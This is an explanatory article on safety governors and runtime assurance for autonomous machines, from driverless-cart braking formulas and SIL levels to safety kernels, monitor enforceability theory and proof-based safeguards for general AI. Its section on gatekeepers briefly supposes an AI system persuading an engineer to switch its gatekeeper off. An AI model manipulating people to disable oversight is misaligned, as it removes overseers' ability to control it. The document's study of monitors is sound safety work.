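# Verified and Hardware-Interlocked Safety Governors for Autonomous Machines, Compared with Ordinary Programs

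## The parts of a machine with a safety governor

A safety governor is a small module that sits between a machine's main controller and its motors or brakes and blocks, changes or replaces any command that would break a stated safety rule. Engineers add one when the main controller's software is too large, or changes too often, for anyone to check it completely. Engineering papers mostly call this arrangement runtime assurance. A trusted monitor supervises an unverified controller while the machine runs, and a simpler controller takes over when the monitor detects danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists road vehicles, walking robots, fixed-wing aircraft, spacecraft and robot arms among the uses of runtime assurance.

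Some governors run software that has a machine-checked mathematical proof. Others run ordinary tested code on a separate microcontroller, or use switches and relays that no software can override. How much safety a governor adds to a machine that would otherwise rely on tested software alone depends on which design its builders chose and how that design can still fail.

### One command, from planner to wheels

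A driverless cart carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. ISO 3691-4, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers such machines, including automated guided carts and autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023). The cart has a route planner, which is a neural network trained on driving data, and a laser scanner, which measures the distance to nearby objects. Springs clamp its brake shut whenever the electric current to the brake stops. The safer version of the cart also has a governor.

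Without the governor, the scanner sends its distances to the planner, which outputs a speed and a steering angle. The motor drive, the electronics that power the wheels, turns these into current. The cart moves, the scanner measures again, and the loop repeats many times a second. Suppose a worker kneels in the aisle behind a half-unwrapped pallet, forming a shape unlike anything in the training data, and the planner classifies it as open floor. The planner outputs "two metres per second, straight ahead", and the cart drives on because nothing between the planner and the wheels can block the command.

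The planner sends its output to the governor as a request. The governor also receives the scanner's distances and the wheel speed. It calculates whether the cart could follow the request for one more cycle and still brake to a stop before reaching the nearest object. If so, the governor passes the request on unchanged. If not, it discards the request and the brake comes on.

Hobbs and colleagues write the main controller's request as u_des, the command that reaches the machine as u_act, and the machine's state (its position, speed and so on) as x. The governor is a function that takes x and u_des and returns u_act. It aims first to keep the state within the safety limits, and then to keep u_act as close to u_des as those limits allow. The function does not depend on how the main controller arrived at its request, so the same governor could supervise a neural network, a conventional program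 or a human driver.

The check has to look ahead. In an example from the same paper, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. If the cart travels at two metres per second and its brake slows it by two metres per second every second, it needs one metre to stop. A governor that brakes only when the worker is half a metre away therefore brakes too late.

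Real carts separate their safety and non-safety parts less cleanly than this example does. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing and certification company, notes that a cart's control system handles both kinds of function together, and that safe control of speed and steering relies on the brakes and on the system that detects people. The governor in the example also depends on them. If it reads the same scanner as the planner, a dirty lens can leave both without reliable data. Engineers call one fault that defeats two supposedly separate protections a common-cause failure.

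### Controllers and safe states

The cart's main controller is its route planner. A main controller is a complex program, often with learned components, that does the machine's work but is not trusted to keep it safe. The fallback controller is the routine that applies the brake. It takes over when the governor intervenes and is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. In the literature, the two are usually called the "primary" and "backup" controllers.

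Without the governor, the cart's safety depends on an ordinary program, meaning control software whose correctness rests on testing and review, with no machine-checked proof and no independent means of enforcement. Such software can be very good, but it is difficult to show how good. The International Electrotechnical Commission warns in its introductory guide to safety-related control systems, IEC (2004), that the complexity of these systems usually makes it impossible in practice to determine every way they can fail or to test everything they can do.

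A fallback controller needs a safe state to bring the machine to, which is a condition the machine can reach and stay in without causing harm. For the cart, the safe state is standing still with the power off. In its guidance for chemical plants, HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, distinguishes passive protective actions, such as removing power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which must keep working to keep the plant safe. Active protection depends heavily on power supplies and other utilities. The cart's spring-loaded brake is passive and stops the cart if the cable is cut or the battery runs out.

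An aeroplane in flight has no such condition, since its wings produce lift only while air moves over them. Hobbs and colleagues observe that ground vehicles, and aircraft that take off vertically, can come to rest in a safe place, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft may need a safe circle to loiter in and a spacecraft a safe orbit. In their opening example, from May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the main controller, and the fallback was a manoeuvre that needed working sensors, a working computer and working control surfaces throughout.

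Stopping the cart is not always safe either. It may block a fire exit or drop its load by braking too hard, so its designers have to decide where and how it stops as well as when.

### Proved, separate, enforced in hardware

People often run together three properties of a governor that have little to do with one another.

In formal verification, engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the governor's software must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets it under listed assumptions. The proof does not determine where the program runs, so a verified governor might share a processor, memory and power supply with the route planner. Unless something prevents it, a malfunctioning planner could then overwrite the governor's data or take up all the processor's time, and a dip in the power supply would stop both programs.

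The governor runs on a safety microcontroller, a small separate computer with its own power supply and its own wire to the brake, so it keeps running if the planner crashes. But the code on this chip may still be an ordinary program, and physical separation doesn't correct programming errors. If a programmer typed a plus instead of a minus in the braking formula, the chip will calculate the wrong result.

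Enforcement in hardware means that a physical or electrical device, called a hardware interlock, prevents the dangerous action whatever the control software commands. IEC gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover makes an electrical circuit cut the motor's power and apply a brake. Hardware enforcement does not require separation from the main controller. On the cart, a simple circuit on the planner's own board could cap the voltage to the motor, and with it the top speed. The cap would hold against any command from the planner, even though the two share a board and nobody has proved anything about the software. It would be crude, because it would apply equally in empty and occupied aisles. Its value is that it does not depend on correct software, whereas safety on the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine notorious for overdosing patients in the 1980s, did.

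Builders can combine the three. For example, proved code might run on a separate microcontroller that has to keep a relay energised for the motor to receive current. But a buyer cannot infer how the governor is wired from the word "verified" on a data sheet.

### How parts fail and how governors err

The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety from the International Labour Organization, divides the failures of control and safety systems into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from physical faults such as wear and tear and happen at unpredictable times. Systematic faults are errors in specification or design that make a system fail under particular conditions, such as a certain combination of inputs or incorrect sensor readings.

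If the contacts of a relay on the cart weld together after three years, that is a random failure, and the cart beside it will probably be fine. A braking formula that assumes a dry floor is a systematic fault. Every cart of that model has it from delivery and will overrun on the same wet ramp. Software does not wear out, so errors in code are all systematic faults.

HSE recommends reliable parts, spare channels and automatic fault detection against random failures. For systematic and shared failures, it recommends careful management from specification to maintenance, independence between protective systems, and diversity, meaning different technology or different software for the same job. A second, identical governor protects the cart against a welded relay but not against the wet ramp, because both governors will compute the same wrong distance. A proof can remove errors in the code, but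 a governor proved correct on the assumption that the floor is dry will still overrun on the wet ramp.

Either kind of fault can cause a missed intervention, in which the governor fails to act when it should and the cart runs into the worker, or a false intervention, in which it acts when it should not and the cart brakes for a floating scrap of plastic wrap. The literature calls the first a failure of omission and the second a failure of commission. Designers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. For example, a wider safety margin around the cart means fewer missed interventions but more pointless stops. A pointless stop in a warehouse mostly wastes time, but an unnecessary pull-up by an aircraft near other traffic could be a hazard, so aircraft designers have much less room to accept false interventions in order to avoid missed ones.

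### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in many industries specify how dependable a protective function must be using the scale in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The standard separates what a safety function does from how likely the equipment is to perform it. For the blade under its cover, IEC specifies that when someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and the brake stops the blade within one second. The required dependability is a safety integrity level, or SIL, in this case SIL 2. Levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and the required level rises with the severity of the possible injury and how often people are exposed to the danger.

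For a function that works continuously, or that the machine needs more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. This applies to a cart among pedestrians. Functions needed less often have a separate scale, based on the chance of failure each time. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the hourly ranges below. The right-hand column converts them into the average time between dangerous failures for one machine that never switches off.

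| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Failure rates this low matter when a whole fleet is running. A thousand carts running day and night accumulate about 8.8 million hours a year. They would have about 88 dangerous failures a year at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and about one at 10⁻⁷. A dangerous failure is the loss of the protection, and it injures someone only if a person is in the way before anyone notices the failure.

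The scale begins at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the lowest rate that HSE lets anyone claim for a control system its makers have not treated as safety-related. For the best protective systems, HSE accepts no claim below 10⁻⁹. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps that limit for a single system, on the grounds that it is about what relatively complex equipment can achieve at present.

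A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function. On the cart, that function includes the scanner, the governor, the wiring and the brake, so using a governor sold as "SIL 3" is not enough to bring the function to SIL 3. Makers of driverless trucks also encounter a different grading system, the performance levels that TÜV Rheinland describes for the safety functions in ISO 3691-4.

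The hourly figures also mean different things for different faults. Engineers can use relay records to estimate how often relays weld. For systematic faults, IEC concedes in the draft that the probability of failure "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a maker claim the target rate after meeting all the standard's requirements, which IEC bases on industrial experience and judgement. A SIL for software therefore describes how carefully people built it, with a failure rate attached by convention. Testing can rarely measure failure rates this low.

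### Learned controllers

Machine learning has made governors more important, because a trained network offers little of what older methods of checking software rely on. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) consider vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models to perceive and plan. They argue that good benchmark scores for such a model do not establish that the whole machine behaves correctly, and that formally verifying the model itself runs into severe problems of scale and specification. Their research agenda puts the learned controller under a runtime monitor, with a verified safe controller ready to take over, as in an older design called Simplex. This arrangement is attractive in practice because, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, checking the governor gets no harder as the main controller grows,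 and engineers need not repeat the check each time they retrain that controller. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. Each time the cart's planner makes a bad request, the scanner, the governor and the brake all have to work.

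## Which dangers a small safety module can prevent

A governor between the planner and the wheels can block a command. That is enough to prevent the cart from driving into a worker, but not to prevent it from staying still when it should move.

The distinction comes from computer security, where engineers build some systems around a security kernel, a small program through which every access to secret data must pass. They can then examine the kernel closely and leave the rest of the software untrusted. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could guarantee safety as well as secrecy, and concluded that it can rigorously guarantee that "certain faults of commission will not occur". A fault of commission is an action the machine should not take, such as driving at a worker. A fault of omission is a failure to take an action it should, such as moving out of a fire exit,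 and a kernel gives no guarantee against it. Here both terms describe the behavior of the whole cart, although the literature also uses them for the governor's own errors.

### What blocking can and cannot do

Rushby (1993) argues in *Critical System Properties* that a kernel influences the software above it only through the facilities it does not provide. If every motor command must pass through the kernel, and the kernel has no operation that drives the cart towards a person, no program above it can do so, whatever its errors. But leaving an operation out cannot make the planner use the operations that remain. In Rushby's example, a kernel can enforce the order "ready, aim, fire" without ensuring that the software performs any of those steps correctly. Similarly, the cart's governor could block driving until the forks are down, but a badly seated pallet would still fall off.

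Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives the formal version of Rushby's condition:

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

Here op is the set of operations that software can perform, inside or outside the kernel, and op* is the set of all finite sequences of those operations. The safety rule, P, must hold for every sequence, even one in which a planner repeats a blocked request a million times. It must also hold for the empty sequence, in which the software does nothing. P therefore cannot be "the cart has left the fire exit", because that is false if the software never moves the cart.

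Designers can prevent some additional dangers by choosing what happens when the software does nothing. Rushby retells a nuclear-reactor example from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A protection program compares plant readings with their limits, marks those beyond their limits as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down on certain combinations of trips. If the program starts with every reading untripped and stalls halfway through, it never checks the remaining readings, and the reactor may keep running when it should shut down. The safer version starts with every reading tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit, so a stall leads to a needless shutdown instead. Both versions need a watchdog timer to break the program out of the stall. This timer is a counter that interrupts the processor unless the program restarts the count in time.

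The cart's motor drive could work the same way, supplying current only while it receives a fresh permission from the governor every tenth of a second. If the governor freezes, the permissions stop, a timer in the drive runs out, and the springs clamp the brake.

A fallback controller can prevent more dangers than blocking alone, because it supplies its own actions, such as steering to the side of the aisle before stopping. The guarantee then depends on the controller, its sensors and the steering all working, which blocking commands cannot ensure. A simple controller can also handle only simple duties, so it can stop the cart but cannot take over the deliveries. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it still needs a pilot or another program to fly it after a governor blocks an autopilot's command.

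### Safety and liveness properties

Computer scientists have an exact version of this distinction. They treat a run of the machine as a sequence of steps σ, finite or endless, and a rule P as the set of runs that comply with it. P is a safety property if every breach has a definite moment after which nothing can repair it:

σ ∉ P ⇒ σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that no continuation of σ′ is in P

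A property P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the whole run satisfies P. "The cart eventually delivers every pallet" is a liveness property, because however long a pallet has waited, the cart may still deliver it later. "The cart never exceeds two metres per second" is a safety property. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not concern anyone's safety, so "The cart never sounds its horn twice in a row" is also a safety property.

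*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) covers every monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can observe only the current run, so it cannot enforce a rule that depends on what the program might have done in other runs. It has no information about later steps, so it must halt a run that breaks the rule now even if those steps would have corrected the problem. It must also act after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that any rule a monitor can enforce under these constraints is a safety property. Rushby had reached the same conclusion informally for kernels, and Schneider's proof extends it to monitors outside a kernel, such as a governor on its own chip.

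Several halting monitors working side by side enforce all their rules together, so engineers can split a long safety rule into short ones and check each separately. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which deals with the small computers that run industrial machinery, cites a proof that combining enforcers can fail for general rules, though it works for safety properties. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule that it implies. For example, a governor that forbids all movement satisfies every speed limit, but it also makes the cart useless.

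Besides halting the planner, a governor can drop one bad command and leave the planner running, or issue a command of its own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that monitors able to suppress and insert actions can enforce strictly more than safety properties. The monitor holds back the program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had taken effect, and releases them once the whole sequence complies with the rule. For example, it can enforce the liveness property "any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit" by withholding every action until the program requests the audit.

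Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that this method can enforce infinite renewal properties. An endless run complies with such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties. When there are two or more resources, it does not include, for example, the rule that a program eventually closes every resource it opens.

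Moving machines can't use most of this extra power. Ligatti and colleagues point out that the method fails for actions that need a response from outside, such as sending an email, and for actions whose effect depends on when they happen. Nearly all of the cart's actions are of the second kind. If the governor holds a steering command for two seconds and then releases it, the cart turns in the wrong place. The cart's governor can use little of the richer theory beyond the ability to insert a brake command.

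### One rule the governor can enforce and one it cannot

Some safety properties cannot be enforced, usually because a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish the steps a monitor can prevent, which they call controllable, from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. In their computer-system examples, a monitor can enforce a rule that forbids any login for three time units after a failure, but no halting monitor can enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of each request.

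One comparable rule for the cart is that it accepts no drive command for three seconds after the scanner detects a person in its path. The governor can observe the detection and the clock but cannot control them. It can still enforce the rule, because only a drive command can break it and the governor can block every drive command. The governor stores the time of the latest detection and discards any drive command that arrives less than three seconds later.

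Suppose the rule is "when the fire alarm sounds, the cart must be clear of the fire exit within 30 seconds", and the planner has crashed with the cart in the doorway. After 29 seconds the cart still complies, because it might yet move. Two seconds later it has broken the rule because time has passed, and, as Schneider observes, a designer cannot stop time. Halting the cart only makes the breach certain. A fallback controller that rolled the cart forward would help if the motor worked and nobody stood in the way, but the governor cannot ensure either condition.

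Designers can often replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that a governor can enforce. Here they could ban the cart entirely from the area around the fire exit and accept longer routes.

"Never hit a person" needs similar treatment, since the governor cannot control where people walk. It can instead enforce its usual check that the cart could still stop in time, with extra distance for a worker who is moving. The designer adds 0.2 metres to the cart's one-metre braking distance to cover one control cycle of a tenth of a second. A worker walking towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.65 metres in the 1.1 seconds before it stops, so the governor must block the command whenever the nearest person is closer than 2.85 metres. For a worker running at four metres per second, the distance rises to 5.6 metres. This check prevents collisions only if people move no faster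 than the designer assumed. Engineers can derive such limits with general methods such as control barrier functions, which measure how much room a machine has left before it can no longer stay safe.

### Conditions for enforcement

In 1972 the Anderson Panel, an American advisory group, set out the requirements for a security kernel, which Rushby summarises as correctness, completeness and protection from tampering. Each requirement has a counterpart on the cart.

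Every command that could cause harm must pass through the governor. This is hard to arrange because people add control paths to machines over the years. The cart's motor drive might also accept commands from a technician's laptop, a handheld remote control or the charging station, and the guarantee fails if even one path bypasses the governor. In Schneider's software example, a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

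The main controller must not be able to alter the governor. In Schneider's terms, the supervised program must be unable to write to the monitor's state variables or to the rules for updating them. A separate chip can provide this protection, and so can an operating-system kernel such as seL4, which keeps programs on the same processor out of each other's memory.

Finally, the governor must be able to decide from the data it has whether a command breaks the rule, before the command takes effect. Basin and colleagues' definition of enforceability requires a procedure that always finishes with a yes or a no. A machine also needs that answer by a deadline, because a correct answer is useless after the wheels have turned. If data is missing, the designer may have to assume the worst case. For example, a loaded cart may take longer to stop than an empty one, so a governor without a load sensor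 must be designed as if the cart always carried its heaviest pallet.

Rushby's theory sets a stricter test for data. Ammann explains that the kernel can guarantee a rule by itself only if it controls the variables in that rule. The cart's governor controls which commands reach the motor, but not the distance to the nearest worker, which it only receives from the scanner. It can therefore strictly guarantee only which commands reach the motor for given scanner readings. Whether that protects anyone depends on how good the readings are.

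### The first safety kernels

Two American universities tried out Rushby's idea in the 1990s. At one of them, the University of Virginia, Wika and Knight designed a kernel to work alongside large amounts of possibly unreliable software. *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (1994) contrasts their design with earlier ones, also called safety kernels, which offered protective services but relied on the application to use them properly.

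*Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies* (Knight and Wika, 1994) lists safety rules for two machines. It gives 42 rules for an experimental brain surgery device, which uses six superconducting magnets to pull a small magnetic "seed" through the brain to a tumour or other site. For the two-megawatt research reactor at their university, it gives 43 rules in a preliminary count. The table shows a selection of these rules, and its last column applies the distinction between blocking and inserting commands.

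| Machine | Rule | What a governor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical device | Requested magnet current stays between −100 and +100 amperes | Block the request |
| Surgical device | X-ray source stays off for 0.2 seconds before switching on | Block the request, using a clock |
| Surgical device | Total X-ray dose in an operation stays below 100 millirem | Block the request, using a running total |
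| Surgical device | Magnet currents go to zero if the seed moves faster than 2 mm per second | Insert a command |
| Reactor | Control rods withdraw no faster than 1.5 mm per second | Block the request |
| Reactor | The regulating rod's position changes at least once per second to follow the power output | Do part of the main controller's work |

Most of these rules suit a small kernel because it can check each one by comparing a few numbers that the equipment already measures. The last rule does not suit it, because a kernel that only blocks commands cannot make the adjustment. It would have to calculate the right rod position, and a kernel that takes on enough duties of this kind becomes a second main controller.

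The rules for the two machines had much the same form. Knight and Wika sorted both sets into the same twelve categories, according to where each failure sits in the chain of causes leading to an accident. They took this as evidence that one reusable kernel could serve many machines once engineers had filled in the numbers. They planned a prototype for only the six categories most closely tied to the devices themselves, because they judged that covering the others would add cost and make the kernel harder to check for less benefit. Wika (1995), in *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, later reported that a kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of rules directly related to device operation, despite certain component failures. He also generated the kernel's source code mechanically from a specification of the rules. He showed that several analysis and testing techniques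 were feasible for checking the result, which falls short of a machine-checked proof.

At George Mason University, Ammann chose traffic lights, where the rules are familiar but the software is not small. Source code for one controller can exceed ten megabytes. His kernel maintains four rules:

- At least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light.
- A light leaves red only after the conflicting directions have been red for a set clearance time.
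- A light stays yellow for a set time before it changes.
- After an error, the lights keep flashing for a minimum period.

Ammann wrote the kernel's specification in Z, a mathematical notation, argued informally that every operation preserves the four rules, and sketched an implementation in the programming language Ada. Working through the mathematics exposed a gap in the original rules, which allowed a direction to conflict with itself. Such a direction could never turn green. The step from specification to code got less scrutiny. The printed Ada excerpt swaps the lists of values for two of its types. A compiler would catch this mistake, but the proofs could not because they cover only the specification.

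He then traced what the kernel would do with a published traffic-light program that had a known fault. In one sequence of events, the program turned the north–south light from green straight to red. The kernel would have rejected this request, because its operation for turning a light red first checks that the light is yellow. Ammann deliberately left out a rule enforcing the minimum time that lights normally stay green, because an emergency vehicle may need to cut that time short and enforcing it could do harm.

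Traffic lights already had a separate hardware unit that forces them into a flashing mode when it detects danger, and Ammann argued for keeping it alongside the kernel. The unit's only check on the yellow and clearance periods is that they total at least 2.6 seconds, a minimum low enough to suit any junction. If the engineer for one junction has specified four seconds of yellow and two of clearance, the unit will accept a total of five seconds but the kernel will reject it. A short circuit can light two conflicting greens even when the software issues correct commands, and only the hardware unit can detect this.

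### Rules about ethics

All these rules concern amperes, seconds and colours, which a machine can measure or set. Weapons pose a harder problem. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) demonstrates a prototype governor that restricts an autonomous weapon's use of lethal force to what the laws of war and the military's rules of engagement allow. Its constraints are written in formal logic, including deontic logic, which expresses what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. When the governor intervenes, it notifies the planning software, which can then look for another course of action, and warns the human operator of a possible ethical violation.

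This is structured like a conventional governor. Blocking can guarantee that the weapon holds fire, which is usually the safe state for the people in its sights. The harder part is getting the facts that the rules depend on. The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but no sensor measures surrender directly, as a scanner measures distance. Another program has to infer it from images, and that program is likely to be as complex and fallible as the main controller. If it labels a surrendering soldier a combatant, the governor will apply its rule correctly and let the weapon fire. The demonstration is therefore evidence only that software can apply such rules once it has the facts.

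A governor that blocks every bad option is no help when all the options are bad, as when a pilotless aircraft with a failing engine must come down somewhere. *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems* (2016), by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, addresses this problem. Their software ranks ethical principles by seriousness and, if no plan respects them all, chooses the plan whose violations are least serious. They used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to verify that the software always follows the ranking. The verification doesn't check whether the software's information is correct, so if it has recorded an occupied field as empty, it can follow the ranking, land there and kill someone.

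### Proof-based safeguards for general AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to AI systems far more capable than a cart's planner. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should run powerful AI only within limits that mathematical proof can guarantee. Their argument relies on the fact that a computer can check a proof mechanically even when the proof is extremely hard to find. An AI system could therefore write a program and a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and people would need to trust only a small proof checker. Schneider had already described a more modest version, proof-carrying code, in which a computer checks a program's proof before running the program.

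*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a checkable proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability of harm, assuming the model is accurate. The cart's stopping rule is a small example. Its world model is the braking formula plus the assumption about walking speed.

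Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the step from the cart to the open world is too large. A proof about symbols applies to the physical world only as far as the model and the measurements are accurate. Engineers have an accurate model of a brake. The harms that people most fear from advanced AI involve human bodies, minds and institutions, and Dickson argued that no one has a nearly precise enough model of these, or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one.

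Schneider's theory also implies that a monitor watching a single run of a program cannot enforce exactly the rule that the program must not leak a secret. Whether the program leaks it depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, so designers must use a stricter rule. A rule against manipulating people seems to have much the same problem, because it depends on what those people would have decided without the manipulation.

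Defenders can answer part of this by pointing out that the framework does not require a perfect model. A model can include uncertainty and err towards caution, as the cart's does when it assumes the heaviest load, and the framework has scales for grading models, specifications and verifiers rather than a single pass mark. A specification can also be narrow. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, chose this approach for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The plan was to build "gatekeepers" that check an AI system's proposals against a mathematical model of one field, such as running an electricity grid.

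The narrow version is credible for the same reason the Virginia rules were. Grid operators already measure frequency, voltage and load, and have equations that relate them. But accepting the narrow version also means accepting most of Dickson's point, because this kind of gatekeeper could keep an AI system from overloading a power line but would have no rule to apply if the same system persuaded an engineer to switch the gatekeeper off.

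## How a governor decides when to take control

Ten times a second, the cart's governor chooses between following the planner's request and braking. It must brake early enough to avoid hitting the worker, but not so early that the cart gets little work done. Many published methods for timing this choice go back to Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s.

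### The Simplex design

Seto, Krogh and colleagues presented Simplex as a way to install new control software while the equipment keeps running, in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998). They demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Crenshaw (2008) described the general technique as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

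The cart's look-ahead check follows this design. Each decision takes four steps:

1. The governor reads the state, which here means the cart's speed and the gap to the nearest person.
2. It calculates the worst state the cart could reach before the governor can next act, assuming it permits the request.
3. It checks whether the fallback controller could still stop the cart safely from that worst state.
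4. If so, it passes the request on. If not, the fallback controller takes over now.

Step 3 ensures that a safe fallback still exists after every permitted command. A condition like this, which stays true throughout the run, is called an invariant. It is true at the start because the cart is parked with nobody near it. Whenever the check passes, the condition will still be true at the next decision, and if the check fails, the governor starts the stop that the previous check showed was available. This reasoning holds whatever the planner does.

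Hobbs and colleagues express this with two sets of states. The constraint set, C_A, contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. The safe set, C_S, is the part of C_A from which the machine can go on obeying the rules. The invariant then reads:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

Suppose a vehicle approaching a wall can slow down by one metre per second every second. It is in the safe set as long as the square of its speed, in metres per second, is no more than twice its distance from the wall, in metres. Doubling the distance therefore raises the maximum safe speed by only about 41 percent.

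Engineers can work out the safe set in advance and give the governor a formula, or they can have the governor simulate the fallback manoeuvre at each decision. A formula is enough for a cart braking in a straight line, but simulation copes better with complicated machines and changing surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues note that a simulation's forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend, and that it can miss a brief violation between the moments it samples.

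The designer also has to choose when the planner gets control back. An unlatched governor returns control as soon as the check passes again, so a cart at the edge of its safe set may alternate between driving and braking several times a second, wearing out the brake and shaking the load. A latched governor keeps the fallback running until a separate release condition holds, such as the aisle having been clear for two seconds or an operator having restarted the cart.

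A machine that faces several hazards may need several fallbacks, and these can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One existing design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may cross the airspace boundary while it climbs. A single integrated governor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it would cost much more and take much longer to develop.

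### The gap the cart needs

The earlier estimate for the cart, 2.85 metres for a worker walking at 1.5 metres per second, assumed that the brake acts at once and that the cart never speeds up before braking. A more careful formula drops both assumptions:

d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) + u(T + (v + aT)/b)

Here d is the gap the governor requires and v is the cart's speed. T is the time until the brake takes hold, 0.3 seconds, which includes 0.1 seconds until the next decision and 0.2 seconds of brake delay. During that time the cart may accelerate at its motor's maximum rate, a = 1 m/s². It then brakes at b = 2 m/s². Meanwhile, a person walks towards the cart at u = 1.6 m/s until the cart stops.

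| Part of the gap | Cart at 2 m/s | Cart at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Cart's travel before the brake takes hold, vT + aT²/2 | 0.65 m | 0.35 m |
| Cart's travel while braking, (v + aT)²/(2b) | 1.32 m | 0.42 m |
| Person's travel until the cart stops, u(T + (v + aT)/b) | 2.32 m | 1.52 m |
| Required gap, d | 4.29 m | 2.29 m |

The distance the person walks makes up more than half of the gap at either speed. Even a parked cart needs 0.79 metres of clear floor before the governor will let it move.

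Suppose the cart is travelling at 2 m/s with a gap of 4.5 metres. The check passes because the formula requires only 4.29 metres. A tenth of a second later, in the worst case the formula allows, the cart is moving at 2.1 m/s and the gap is 4.14 metres. The formula now requires 4.52 metres, so the check fails and the governor brakes. The brake takes hold 0.2 seconds later. From the failed check until the cart stops, the cart and the walker together cover 3.92 metres. That leaves about 0.2 metres to spare, the same margin by which the first check passed.

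The formula assumes the worst-case acceleration, whatever the planner has requested. The governor could instead use the requested acceleration. For a cart commanded to hold a steady 2 m/s, a is then zero and the required gap falls to 3.68 metres, but the guarantee also depends on the motor drive following the command.

The braking figure matters more. Suppose engineers measured 2 m/s² on clean concrete, but the cart brakes at only 1.5 m/s² on a dusty floor. At 2 m/s it now needs 5.34 metres, but the governor still permits that speed at 4.29 metres. In the worst case, the cart is still moving at about 0.8 m/s when it reaches the person. If the cart brakes at only 1 m/s², it needs 7.45 metres. In both cases the governor carries out its four steps correctly, but the invariant is false because step 3 relies on a stop that the cart cannot make.

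*RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, addresses the general problem that physical failures change how a machine responds to commands, so a Simplex design made for the undamaged machine may not work on the damaged one. On the cart, the simplest remedy is to always use the pessimistic figure, setting b to 1.5. A gap of 4.29 metres then permits only 1.62 m/s, so the cart loses about a fifth of its speed at that distance, whether the floor is clean or dusty.

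### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Under Simplex, the planner has either full control or none. A governor can instead change the planner's command only as much as safety requires, as a driver approaching a wall would ease off the accelerator long before braking hard.

The usual tool is a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the cart and a wall, a suitable h is the distance left over after braking, where g is the gap:

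h = g − v²/(2b)

The governor then limits how fast h may shrink. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, with u now standing for the command rather than a person's speed, every command must satisfy

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes. L_f h is the part that doesn't depend on the command, and L_g h·u is the part that the command controls. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the inequality lets h fall quickly when the machine is far from the edge. At the edge α is zero, so h may not fall at all and the machine cannot cross.

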